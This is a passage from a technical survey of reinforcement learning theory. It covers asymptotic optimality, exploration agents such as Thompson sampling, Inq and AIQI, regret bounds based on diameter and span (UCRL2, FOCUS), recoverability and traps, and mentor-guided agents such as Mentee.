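The first theorem rules out strong asymptotic optimality for every computable discount function. Suppose a deterministic agent is strongly optimal and acts in $\mu$, where the best value is 1/2. Whenever it begins a full trial of "down", it forgoes a quarter of its remaining weight, so its value is at most $\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2} = 3/8$. If this happened infinitely often, its value could not converge to 1/2, so there is a last full trial. Let $T$ be a time after that trial. As in Orseau's proof, the agent cannot distinguish $\nu_T$ from $\mu$,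 so it never unlocks the path in $\nu_T$ and gets at most 1/2. Taking "down" from any later step onwards is worth at least 3/4, so the agent's value always stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

The proof can rely on a last trial because a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment produces a single history. An agent that explores at random may have no last trial. Each possible trial affects the agent's value only in proportion to its probability, so the value can approach 1/2 while trials continue at an ever lower rate.

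The second theorem is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. If a program computes the policy, an environment can run that program as a subroutine and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses. The agent then gets 0 at every step, when any other action would have earned 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple modification extends the argument to randomised policies, at least for strong optimality. An agent that meets the strong standard for all computable environments can therefore exist only in theory, like AIXI.

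By the third theorem, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, because the horizon grows too fast. The remaining weight at step $t$ is $1/t$, so an agent at step 1,000 has half of its remaining weight on the next thousand steps. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, and a better path becomes available only after the agent has taken "down" from some step $t$ until step $2t$. If the agent makes such trials infinitely often, its average value repeatedly falls to at least 1/64 below the optimum. If it makes only finitely many, it misses a path that becomes available later and ends up at least 1/8 below the optimum at every step.

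### Optimism with a limited list of candidates

Deterministic agents can still be strongly optimal in smaller classes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) gives a simple algorithm for a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment with the highest attainable value among those consistent with its history, and follows the best policy for that environment. When an observation refutes that choice, the agent picks again.

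A finite list allows only finitely many refutations, so at some point the agent settles on a candidate $\nu$ for good. From then on, $\nu$ correctly predicts the results of the agent's policy, and the agent gets the value it expected. That value is at least as high as the best value in the true environment, because the true environment was also on the list when the agent picked $\nu$. The agent may be wrong about actions it never takes, but no action could have given it a higher value. The proof assumes geometric discounting, which is time-consistent, so the most promising candidate stays the most promising until an observation refutes it.

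There is also a bound on how long this agent performs badly, because it can fall short by more than a fixed amount only during the last few steps before a refutation. With ten candidates and $\gamma = 0.9$, at most 460 steps can have a normalised shortfall above 0.01.

In stochastic environments, evidence makes a wrong candidate improbable but may never rule it out. Sunehag and Hutter therefore drop a candidate when the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any candidate gives. The agent may drop the true environment by bad luck, so the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour holds with probability $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidates in the class $\mathcal{M}$. For 11 candidates and $z = 0.001$, this is 99%. Sunehag and Hutter also extend the results to compact classes. Such a class can be infinite,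 but a finite set of environments can approximate it to any given accuracy.

Optimism can fail badly when the list of candidate environments is infinite. Suppose the candidates are $\mu$ and all the $\nu_T$, the true environment is $\mu$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. However many times the agent has taken "down" without reward, one or two more "down" steps would open the path to a reward of 1 in some remaining candidate. This prospect is worth more than the certain 1/2 from "up", so the optimistic agent takes "down" forever and receives nothing.

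### Weak optimality through bursts of exploration

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* constructs a weakly optimal agent for the full class of deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent acts on the first environment consistent with its history in a fixed list of all candidate environments. At each step $k$, it also has probability $1/k$ of starting a burst of $\log k$ random actions. With natural logarithms, the bursts take up about 95 of the first million steps on average, so they hardly affect the average shortfall.

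The agent moves down the list but never past the true environment, so it eventually stays with one candidate. Suppose acting on this candidate were much worse than optimal often enough to affect the average. At those moments, following the best policy for the true environment would produce an observation that refutes the candidate within some fixed number $h$ of steps. With two actions, a long enough burst copies that policy by chance with probability $2^{-(h+1)}$. The agent makes infinitely many bursts at such moments, so with probability 1 at least one of them refutes the candidate, which contradicts the agent staying with it.

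BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, replaces random bursts of exploration with planned ones and handles stochastic environments. By default, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon exceeds a threshold, it follows the policy with the highest expected information gain for that whole horizon. The threshold falls slowly towards zero.

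The total information the agent expects to gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. If the entropy is 10 bits and the threshold is 0.1 bits, the agent expects to start at most 100 exploration phases. Between phases, no course of action would teach it much over the next horizon, so its predictions about all of them are nearly right and the Bayes-optimal policy is close to the best one. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise a single phase could take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) also shows that a careful combination of the Bayes-optimal policy and an exploring policy achieves minimax bounds on sample complexity, the best possible worst-case bounds on how much experience an agent needs.

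### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed his method for bandits in 1933. In Leike and colleagues' version, the agent draws one environment $\rho$ at random from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a tolerance that shrinks to zero. Then it draws again. The agent explores without ever deciding to, because it sometimes draws an environment in which an untested path is best and keeps to each draw long enough to follow such a path to the end.

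This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and the theorem needs no condition on the discount function. The proof looks at a late draw and sorts the candidates into three groups:

- **Nearly refuted candidates.** Their total posterior weight is tiny, so the agent rarely draws one of them.
- **Candidates that make wrong predictions about the agent's own policy.** A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth, so the total weight of these candidates goes to zero as well.
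- **Candidates that agree with the truth about the agent's own policy.** These hold nearly all the weight, and the agent almost always draws one of them.

It remains to show that a draw $\rho$ from the last group does no harm, even though $\rho$ may be false. The agent's own policy includes some probability of drawing $\rho$ now and again at the next draw. If $\rho$ keeps a weight of at least 0.01, the agent follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ throughout both periods with probability at least 0.0001. Any disagreement between $\rho$ and $\mu$ about that policy would therefore show up, reduced by a factor of at most 10,000, as a disagreement about the agent's own policy. That disagreement goes to zero while the factor stays fixed, so $\rho$ and $\mu$ come to agree about the optimal policy for $\rho$. The same argument applies to the optimal policy for $\mu$, and so

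$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \leq V^*_\rho = V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu$$

The agent's policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. The agent may still have false beliefs about actions that look bad under every candidate environment it is likely to draw, since it has no reason to try them. BayesExp, by contrast, eventually learns to predict the results of all policies, including those it knows to be poor.

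Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, using another set of unlocking environments. In these, action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 in the home state, and the agent must take action $\alpha$ twice in a row to test whether a better state has become reachable. If the better state never becomes reachable, the agent still makes this test infinitely often with probability 1. After the first $\alpha$ it would do best to turn back, but it is committed to the environment it sampled and takes $\alpha$ again. For $\gamma = 0.9$, its value at that point is at most 0.405, compared with 0.45 for turning back. This shortfall recurs forever, although its probability at any given step goes to zero. The 2016 paper left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, though later work sometimes describes it as weakly optimal.

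An agent that becomes optimal in the limit can also lose a lot of reward along the way. In the bandit described earlier, the first lever gives $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal player stays with the first lever and loses $\varepsilon n$ over $n$ steps. Thompson sampling never pulls the first lever, because some other lever is best in every candidate environment. It tries about $n/2$ levers before it finds the good one, and so loses about $n/2$. This assumes a new draw after each pull. An agent that kept to each draw for an effective horizon would repeat each worthless pull many times and lose more.

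In other classes the two agents can be almost the same. If the mixture $\xi$ is itself one of the candidates, the agent can give it a prior weight of 0.99. The posterior weight of $\xi$ then stays at 0.99 because its predictions match those of the whole mixture, so the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99% of its draws.

### Inq

In 2016 it was an open question whether any randomised agent could be strongly optimal for all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues showed that one could, with an agent they named Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Like BayesExp, Inq combines the Bayes-optimal policy with exploration for information, but it never commits to a whole phase of exploration.

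For every length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step *expedition* with the highest expected information gain, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. At each step it may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one that would have begun $k$ steps earlier. It does so with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities for all $m$ and $k$ from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. To complete an expedition of three steps, it must choose to go on three separate times, each with probability at most 1/36, so it completes such an expedition at most once in 46,656 attempts. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency for a reason. If the agent committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply at the start of each one, and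 that would happen infinitely often.

As with BayesExp, the proof depends on a limit to how much the agent can learn, which here requires the prior to have finite entropy. If expeditions of some length $m$ stayed informative, their probability would stay above some positive level, and Inq would complete infinitely many of them and gain unlimited information. That would exceed the limit, so the expected gain from every expedition must go to zero. The agent's predictions over any fixed number of steps then become accurate for every course of action, and its best guess becomes nearly optimal. The total probability of exploring also goes to zero, so Inq almost always follows its best guess for a whole horizon. In an unlocking environment whose path is already open, expeditions that could discover the path remain informative, so Inq keeps trying until it succeeds.

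The theorem requires a *bounded horizon*, meaning that for each $\varepsilon$, a single number of steps is enough at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. If the horizon grew without limit, it might grow faster than the agent could learn to predict that far ahead accurately. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

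Approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling were also tested in grid worlds with one reward dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on its tile. Averaged over 50 runs with $\gamma = 0.99$, the three agents performed about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp were level and Thompson sampling did worse, likely because the planner looked only six steps ahead. When the Thompson agent sampled a world in which the dispenser was farther away than that, it found no reward within its planning range and moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new tiles. Six steps are a small part of the effective horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the result is better evidence about the effects of short planning than about the theorems.

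### Optimality without a model of the environment

All these agents reason about candidate environments, but many practical systems learn only how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, the first agent of this second kind with an optimality proof for general environments. AIQI holds a Bayesian mixture over ways of predicting its own future discounted reward. At each step it predicts this reward for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability $\tau$ it picks at random.

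For any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be set up so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. This guarantee is slightly weaker than strong optimality because the agent never stops making random moves. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem requires a $\tau$ of at most 0.001. The random moves ensure that the agent's predictions become accurate even for actions it rarely chooses. Once they are accurate, the agent could gain little by changing any single action, now or at any point in the near future, and Kim and Lee show that it could then gain little from a longer plan either.

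The proof assumes geometric discounting or a discount function that falls faster. It also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors includes the correct predictor of the rewards AIQI will receive. This condition is circular, since those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including ones that consult the device.

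Under the same assumptions, AIQI's value under AIXI's mixture of environments also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, so in the long run it does almost as well by that measure as AIXI would from the same position. Unlike AIXI, AIQI may fail to learn from a history that another policy produced, because it then learns the value of that policy's actions when the same policy continues afterwards.

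The guarantee puts no bound on how long this takes. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI takes an action it rates as inferior with probability 0.0005 per step. If a better path opens only after three such actions in a row, with no earlier sign of it, AIQI tries that sequence about once in eight billion steps.

### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

In a trap, all policies do equally badly, so the shortfall is zero. Cohen et al. (2020) write that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". An agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives nothing afterwards therefore meets the strong standard.

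If the evidence in the two-door example makes it 99% likely that door A leads to endless reward and door B to none, a Bayes-optimal agent takes door A. Thompson sampling has a 1% chance of taking door B. The optimistic agent ignores the probabilities. Each world offers a value of 1, so it acts as if it were in whichever world comes first on its list. From the second step onwards, all three agents have a shortfall of zero, whichever door they took.

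An agent's behaviour over any finite number of steps doesn't affect whether it is asymptotically optimal. It could waste its first million steps and still meet the standard, even though its own discount function gives those steps nearly all the weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first thousand steps alone carry more than 99.99% of the total. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between a standard that depends only on the distant future and a discount function that favours the present. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, but think these are probably impossible without further assumptions.

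The standard also pushes agents towards traps. A place that looks deadly might contain a hidden treasure in some environment of the class, so an agent that must do well in every environment has to explore it. Leike and colleagues conclude informally that, in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues later developed this idea into a theorem about the agent's destruction.

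*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* treats the problem as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning where some mistakes are final. Cohen and colleagues argue that one can still require an agent to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in. That is reasonable for an agent that has already made its mistakes, but it gives an agent in front of the two doors no reason to prefer either. The guarantee is more useful where the agent can make up for past mistakes, because optimality in mean then also implies sublinear regret, under mild conditions on the discount function.

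## The view that mistakes can be assumed recoverable

Much of the theory of regret considers only worlds without traps, where some route leads back from every state. After a wrong move, a learner then loses at most the reward it misses while getting back. Theorists can therefore bound the reward that a learner loses within a given number of steps, and many of the learners that meet such bounds run on an ordinary computer.

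The cost of the trip depends on how far apart the states are. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by the *diameter* of a Markov decision process:

$$d=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\tau^{\pi}(s,s')\right]$$

Here $\tau^\pi(s,s')$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. The diameter $d$ is the largest expected travel time between any two states, using the fastest policy for each pair. Suppose 20 rooms form a ring, with four actions in each: move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or press one of two buttons that may give a reward. The farthest room is ten steps away, so $d = 10$. If the doors opened on half of all attempts, $d$ would be 20. A process with finitely many states has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating.

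In such a process, the best attainable long-run average reward, $\rho^*$, is the same from every state. Jaksch and colleagues define regret after $T$ steps as $T\rho^*$ minus the reward the agent has collected. The expected reward of the best informed policy over $T$ steps is within order $d$ of $T\rho^*$, so this regret is nearly the same as the one defined earlier.

### UCRL2

The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent counts how often it has taken each action $a$ in each state $s$, a number $N(s,a)$, and records the average reward $\hat r$ and the observed frequencies $\hat p$ of the next states. It then considers every process plausible whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ are close enough to these records:

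$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\leq\sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}},\qquad \sum_{s'}|\tilde p(s')-\hat p(s')|\leq\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $t$ the current step and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the agent in the ring has tried one action in one room 10,000 times after a million steps, it knows the average reward to within 0.09, but the second sum may still be as large as 0.73. The sets for an action shrink as the agent tries it. They slowly widen while the agent neglects it, because $t$ keeps growing, so an action that once looked poor becomes worth testing again.

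Next, the agent looks for the plausible process and policy that together give the highest average reward. For each action, it assumes the highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the second condition permits from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It repeats this calculation until the values settle. Each round takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations, or 1,600 for the ring.

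The agent then follows the resulting policy for an episode. The episode ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as many times during that episode as in all earlier episodes combined. Under this rule the agent rarely changes its plan, which matters because each change may leave it in the wrong place for the new plan. In the ring, the agent plans at most about 1,330 times in a million steps.

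Optimism works here for much the same reason as with a finite list of candidates. As *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) explains, the agent either has no regret or soon learns more about the actions it overrated. It must still be able to use that evidence, which it cannot do if a mistake has trapped it.

### What the bound promises

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

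$$34\,dS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

from any starting state and for every $T > 1$.

The proof assumes that the true process is among the plausible ones, which is very likely. The optimistic model's average reward is then at least $\rho^*$, apart from a small computing error. The agent's regret is therefore at most the amount by which the model overestimates the reward from the agent's policy. Most of this overestimate comes from errors in the transition probabilities, and the diameter $d$ limits their effect. No state can be worth over $d$ points of total reward more than another, because the agent could move from the worse state to the better one and lose at most $d$ on average. An error of order $\sqrt{S/N}$ thus adds at most about $d\sqrt{S/N}$ to the regret at each visit. The sum of $1/\sqrt N$ over all visits is at most of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, and multiplying by $d\sqrt S$ gives $dS\sqrt{AT}$.

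Without its constant and logarithm, the bound for the ring is 400,000 after a million steps, or 0.4 per step, and 0.04 per step after a hundred million. The full bound is much weaker, and with $\delta = 0.05$ it takes about 4.7 billion steps to fall below one point per step. It is uninformative until then, because no learner can lose more than one point per step.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If there are at least ten states and ten actions, and $d$ and $T$ are not too small, then for any learner there is a process in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{dSAT}$. The process consists of many copies of a pair of states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. From a state with reward 0, every action has probability $4/d$ of leading to the state with reward 1, except for one action in one copy, which has a slightly higher probability. The learner has to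 find this action among roughly $SA/4$ candidates, and when $d$ is large, most attempts leave the learner in the same state. With the ring's numbers, $\sqrt{dSAT}$ is 0.028 per step after a million steps, about 14 times smaller than the upper bound.

Being able to recover from mistakes also helps when the environment changes. If the process changes $\ell-1$ times and its diameter never exceeds $d$, restarting UCRL2 at growing intervals keeps regret to the order of $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}dS\sqrt A$. The agent can discard what it has learned and start again because its earlier actions have not cut it off from any state.

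With 20 states and four actions, the simplified bound reaches one point per step at a diameter of 25 after a million steps, and at a diameter of 250 after a hundred million. At larger diameters it gives no information. If there is no route back, $d$ is infinite and the bound gives no information at any $T$. A better analysis could not fix this, because Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, prove that for any learner there is a process of diameter at most $d$ in which it loses at least a quarter of a point per step, on average, throughout the first $dSA/32$ steps. With 20 states, four actions and a diameter of a million, that period lasts 2.5 million steps. It grows in proportion to $d$, so no guarantee of sublinear regret is possible when $d$ has no limit.

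### What replaces the diameter

A single unreachable state makes the diameter infinite, even if the agent loses nothing by never going there. UCRL2 itself fails in this case because it assumes that the state gives the highest possible reward and that every other state has a small chance of leading to it. No amount of experience fully rules this out. The diameter also measures steps rather than lost reward, which is what matters to the agent.

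Recent work uses the *span of the optimal bias* instead. The bias of a state is the total reward, above or below the long-run rate, that an optimal policy collects when it starts there:

$$h^*(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-\rho^*)\,\middle|\,s_1=s\right]$$

(If the sum oscillates, its running average replaces it.) The span $b$ is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. It is the most reward an agent can lose by being in a bad position, if it knows the process and acts optimally from then on. The span is never larger than the diameter, and it is finite in every weakly communicating process.

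Zamir and colleagues give an example that shows how diameter and span differ. In state 1, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1/2, while "leave" gives no reward and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to state 2. In state 2, "leave" always leads back to state 1. In the first version, staying in state 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. In the second, it gives a reward of 1 once and returns the agent to state 1. Both versions have a diameter of 1,000. In the first, an agent that starts in state 1 misses a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps on average, so the span is 1,000. In the second, the best policy is to remain in state 1, and starting in state 2 adds only 1/2 to the total reward, so the span is 1/2.

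Researchers took more than a decade to find an efficient algorithm with a good regret bound in terms of the span. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL of 2009 replaced the diameter with the span, but it needs a limit on the span in advance and there is no efficient way to run it. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents the first efficient algorithm that achieves regret of the optimal order, $\sqrt{bSAT}$, without needing that limit. However, its guarantee reaches this order only after about $b^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is more than $10^{74}$ for the ring, with its span of 10.

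FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, achieves the same order in every weakly communicating process and reaches it much sooner. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs $bS^3A$ steps if it is given the span and $b^2S^3A$ if it is not, which for the ring means 320,000 and 3.2 million steps. Like UCRL2, FOCUS replans whenever one of its counts doubles. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has little data on, and it limits how far the estimated value of any state can exceed that of the worst state. This chosen limit is in effect an assumption about how much worse one state can be than another, and the lower it is, the less the agent explores.

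In a deterministic process such as the ring, an agent that knows the span has a regret of about $bSA$, however long it runs. For the ring this is 800 points, compared with the 28,000 that $\sqrt{bSAT}$ gives after a million steps.

The two-state example also shows how not knowing the span puts a learner at a disadvantage. A learner that wants low regret in the first version must find out what happens in state 2. In the second version this search is wasted, and reaching state 2 takes about 1,000 attempts that each lose half a point. A learner that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the first version and never search. Zamir and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, the part of the regret that matters early on must grow with the square of the span. The disadvantage disappears in the setting of *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward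 RL* (2025), where the learner has a simulator and can test any action in any state without having to travel there.

Other recent results also use the span. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) analyzes a method that learns the value of actions without building a model, and assumes only weak communication. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies policies that must still do well if the transition probabilities differ somewhat from those the learner samples. It needs two spans, one for the original process and one for the worst case nearby, and proves that the first does not determine the second. A bad position can therefore lose the learner little reward in the process it samples but much more in a slightly different one.

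The analysis of FOCUS uses the assumption that mistakes are recoverable to turn a bound on the *$\gamma$-regret* into a bound on ordinary regret. Zamir and colleagues first bound the $\gamma$-regret, which adds up the differences between the best normalised discounted value from the agent's current state and the reward it receives. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so it can stay low even when mistakes are irreversible. Jaksch and colleagues criticise a similar measure because, with $\gamma = 0$, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward scores perfectly, even if it never visits the states with the best rewards. In a weakly communicating process, this flaw disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$, ordinary regret exceeds the $\gamma$-regret by at most $2b$.

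### Recovery when no state ever recurs

All these bounds depend on the number of states, but in a general environment the agent can never return to an earlier state. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) therefore require only that the agent can return to the same level of reward.

They compare two people. One has taken $k$ arbitrary actions and then learns what the environment is. The other has acted optimally from the start. The environment is *value-stable* if the first person can keep up with the second from then on, apart from a loss that becomes a vanishing fraction of $k$. Formally, let $r^\nu_i$ be the rewards of the second person in environment $\nu$. For every history $h_{<k}$ there must be a policy whose rewards $r_i$ satisfy

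$$P\left(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n}r^\nu_i-\sum_{i=k}^{k+n}r_i>\ell(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\,\middle|\,h_{<k}\right)\leq\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$$

where $\ell(k,\varepsilon)/k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ have a finite sum over $n$.

An agent that can regain the best long-run average after any mistake may still fail to achieve that average if recovery takes too long. Suppose that a mistake at step $k$ always loses the agent the reward of the next $k/10$ steps. If the agent keeps exploring, each mistake takes away a tenth as many steps of reward as it has lived so far, and its average reward never settles at the best level. Losing the reward of only $\sqrt k$ steps would be harmless, because that loss is a shrinking share of the steps so far and is already down to 1% at step 10,000.

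For every countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct one policy that achieves the best long-run average reward in each of them. In the deterministic case, the agent adopts the first environment on its list that fits its history and acts on it until its average reward is close to the best that environment allows. It then picks a candidate that allows a higher average and tries to reach it. If it fails, it drops the candidate. If it comes close, it returns to its first hypothesis with a stricter tolerance and repeats the process. The average reward over a single history can't keep approaching two different values as the tolerance shrinks, so one of the two hypotheses eventually fails. Once the agent has adopted the true environment, it continues to test others, but value-stability ensures that the share of reward lost to these tests shrinks toward zero.

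The class includes every finite communicating Markov decision process (which Ryabko and Hutter call ergodic) and some environments that no finite set of hidden states can describe. The theorem gives no rate, so we can't calculate a loss after a million steps as we did for the ring.

### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

Ryabko and Hutter designed a policy for the purpose. Leike instead gives conditions under which any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret. The main condition is on the environment $\mu$, which is *recoverable* if

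$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Both terms are the value of acting optimally from step $t$ onwards. In the first, the agent has also acted optimally until then, and in the second, it has followed an arbitrary policy $\pi$, possibly the worst one. In the example with the two doors, the difference between the terms is 1 at every step after the first.

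The theorem also places three conditions on the discount function:

- Every step must have a positive weight. An agent doesn't care what happens at steps of weight zero, and might lose everything there.
- The weights must never increase. Otherwise the agent could make its expensive moves at steps with a low weight, although regret counts those steps in full.
- The effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age, as it must for BayesExp and for the same reason.

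The proof compares the agent with any rival policy. Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to the best value from its own history, and recoverability brings that close to the best value from the rival's history. From some step $t_0$ onwards, the rival's expected discounted future reward therefore exceeds the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$. Regret has no discounting, so a final lemma converts this into a bound on the difference in total reward over $m$ steps:

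$$t_0+\varepsilon(m-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}H_m(\varepsilon)$$

With $t_0 = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million steps, this is about 11,500 points, or 0.0115 per step. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the average loss goes to zero. The theorem does not give the size of $t_0$, so it does not give a rate of convergence either.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class if the discount function meets the three conditions. Leike and colleagues call the recoverability assumption unavoidable here. Without it, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss in the distant future for an early reward. Geometric discounting meets the three conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy, because its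 horizon never grows, so a detour of fixed length always takes up the same share of it. If the horizon grows, every communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes it only partially.

The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

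### The costliest mistake sets the bound

A common complaint about regret bounds of this kind is that the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee. Suppose one room in the ring contains a pit that takes 10,000 steps to climb out of, during which the agent earns nothing, while the best policy earns close to 1 point per step. Diameter and span are then both about 10,000. The simplified bound for UCRL2 allows a loss of more than one point per step for the first 176 billion steps. The newer bound, $\sqrt{bSAT}$, is much tighter, but after a hundred million steps it still allows a loss of 0.09 per step, compared with 0.003 without the pit. This makes the guarantee 32 times weaker, even if the agent never goes near the pit.

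Two papers offer partial remedies. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* replaces the diameter in UCRL2's bound with a measure of the reward forgone in travelling between states, so a long path through high-reward states adds little to it. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives each state a local diameter, so a remote region need not worsen the bound everywhere. Neither changes how the agent should behave at the edge of the pit, where an optimistic agent still assumes the best about an untried action.

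One proposal is to treat such places as near-traps. For an agent with 5,000 steps left, the pit is as bad as a real trap, because the agent will not get out in time, whereas an agent with ten million steps left loses only 0.1% of them. The agent would then be optimistic where discovering an error would use a small share of its remaining steps, and pessimistic where it would use a large share. It would start with actions that are safe in every environment it considers possible, and use what it learned to establish that further actions are safe. In the ring, it would explore the other 19 rooms first and enter the last one only if the evidence ruled out a pit.

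The proposal aims for bounds that depend on how common harmful mistakes are, so that one remote pit would matter less and agents could learn from less data. This is still a conjecture, with no regret bound to support it. The proposal also needs a prior that correctly marks some actions as safe, and those actions may reveal too little for the agent ever to reach the best policy. If the agent reaches a state where it knows no safe action, the method does not specify an action.

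## The view that an agent should ask for help or hold back

An agent that knows of no safe action can hand the choice to someone who does. In the two-door example, a mentor already knows which door is right, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The agent watches the mentor walk through door A, receives a reward of 1, and never has to try door B.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that no learner can avoid traps without prior knowledge, but that this requirement is modest because people already have such knowledge about any task they can do themselves. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the algorithm, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to specify formally. Kosoy therefore prefers a procedure in which a person sometimes acts and the agent watches.

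Relying on a mentor also weakens the performance guarantee. The agent usually aims to do as well as its mentor, or only to avoid catastrophe as reliably as the mentor does, which can be far from optimal if the mentor is mediocre. Cohen and colleagues settled for this weaker kind of guarantee after proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in sufficiently difficult environments. They knew of no stronger guarantee for general environments that avoids this problem.

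### Mentee

The agent, Mentee, either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets the mentor choose. It keeps a posterior over environments, which it updates after every step, and a posterior over the policies the mentor might be following, which it updates only after steps at which the mentor chose. It needs the second posterior to estimate how much it would learn by deferring, since that depends on what the mentor would do.

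Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for the next $m$ steps. This counts information about the environment and about the mentor. The probability of deferring at step $t$ is

$$q(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\geq 1}\frac{p_{m,0}+p_{m,1}+\cdots+p_{m,K}}{m^2(m+1)},\qquad p_{m,k}=\min\left\{\eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})/m,\ 1\right\}$$

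where $K$ is the smaller of $m-1$ and $t$, and the constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent defers. Each length $m$ contributes at most $m$ terms, so the total never exceeds 1. The terms with $k>0$ keep up the chance of deferring after an informative stretch has begun. If three steps with the mentor looked informative at step 50, the probability stays raised at steps 51 and 52 as well, so the mentor sometimes completes all three. Inq has a similar rule but plans its own expeditions, whereas Mentee learns whatever the mentor's behaviour happens to reveal.

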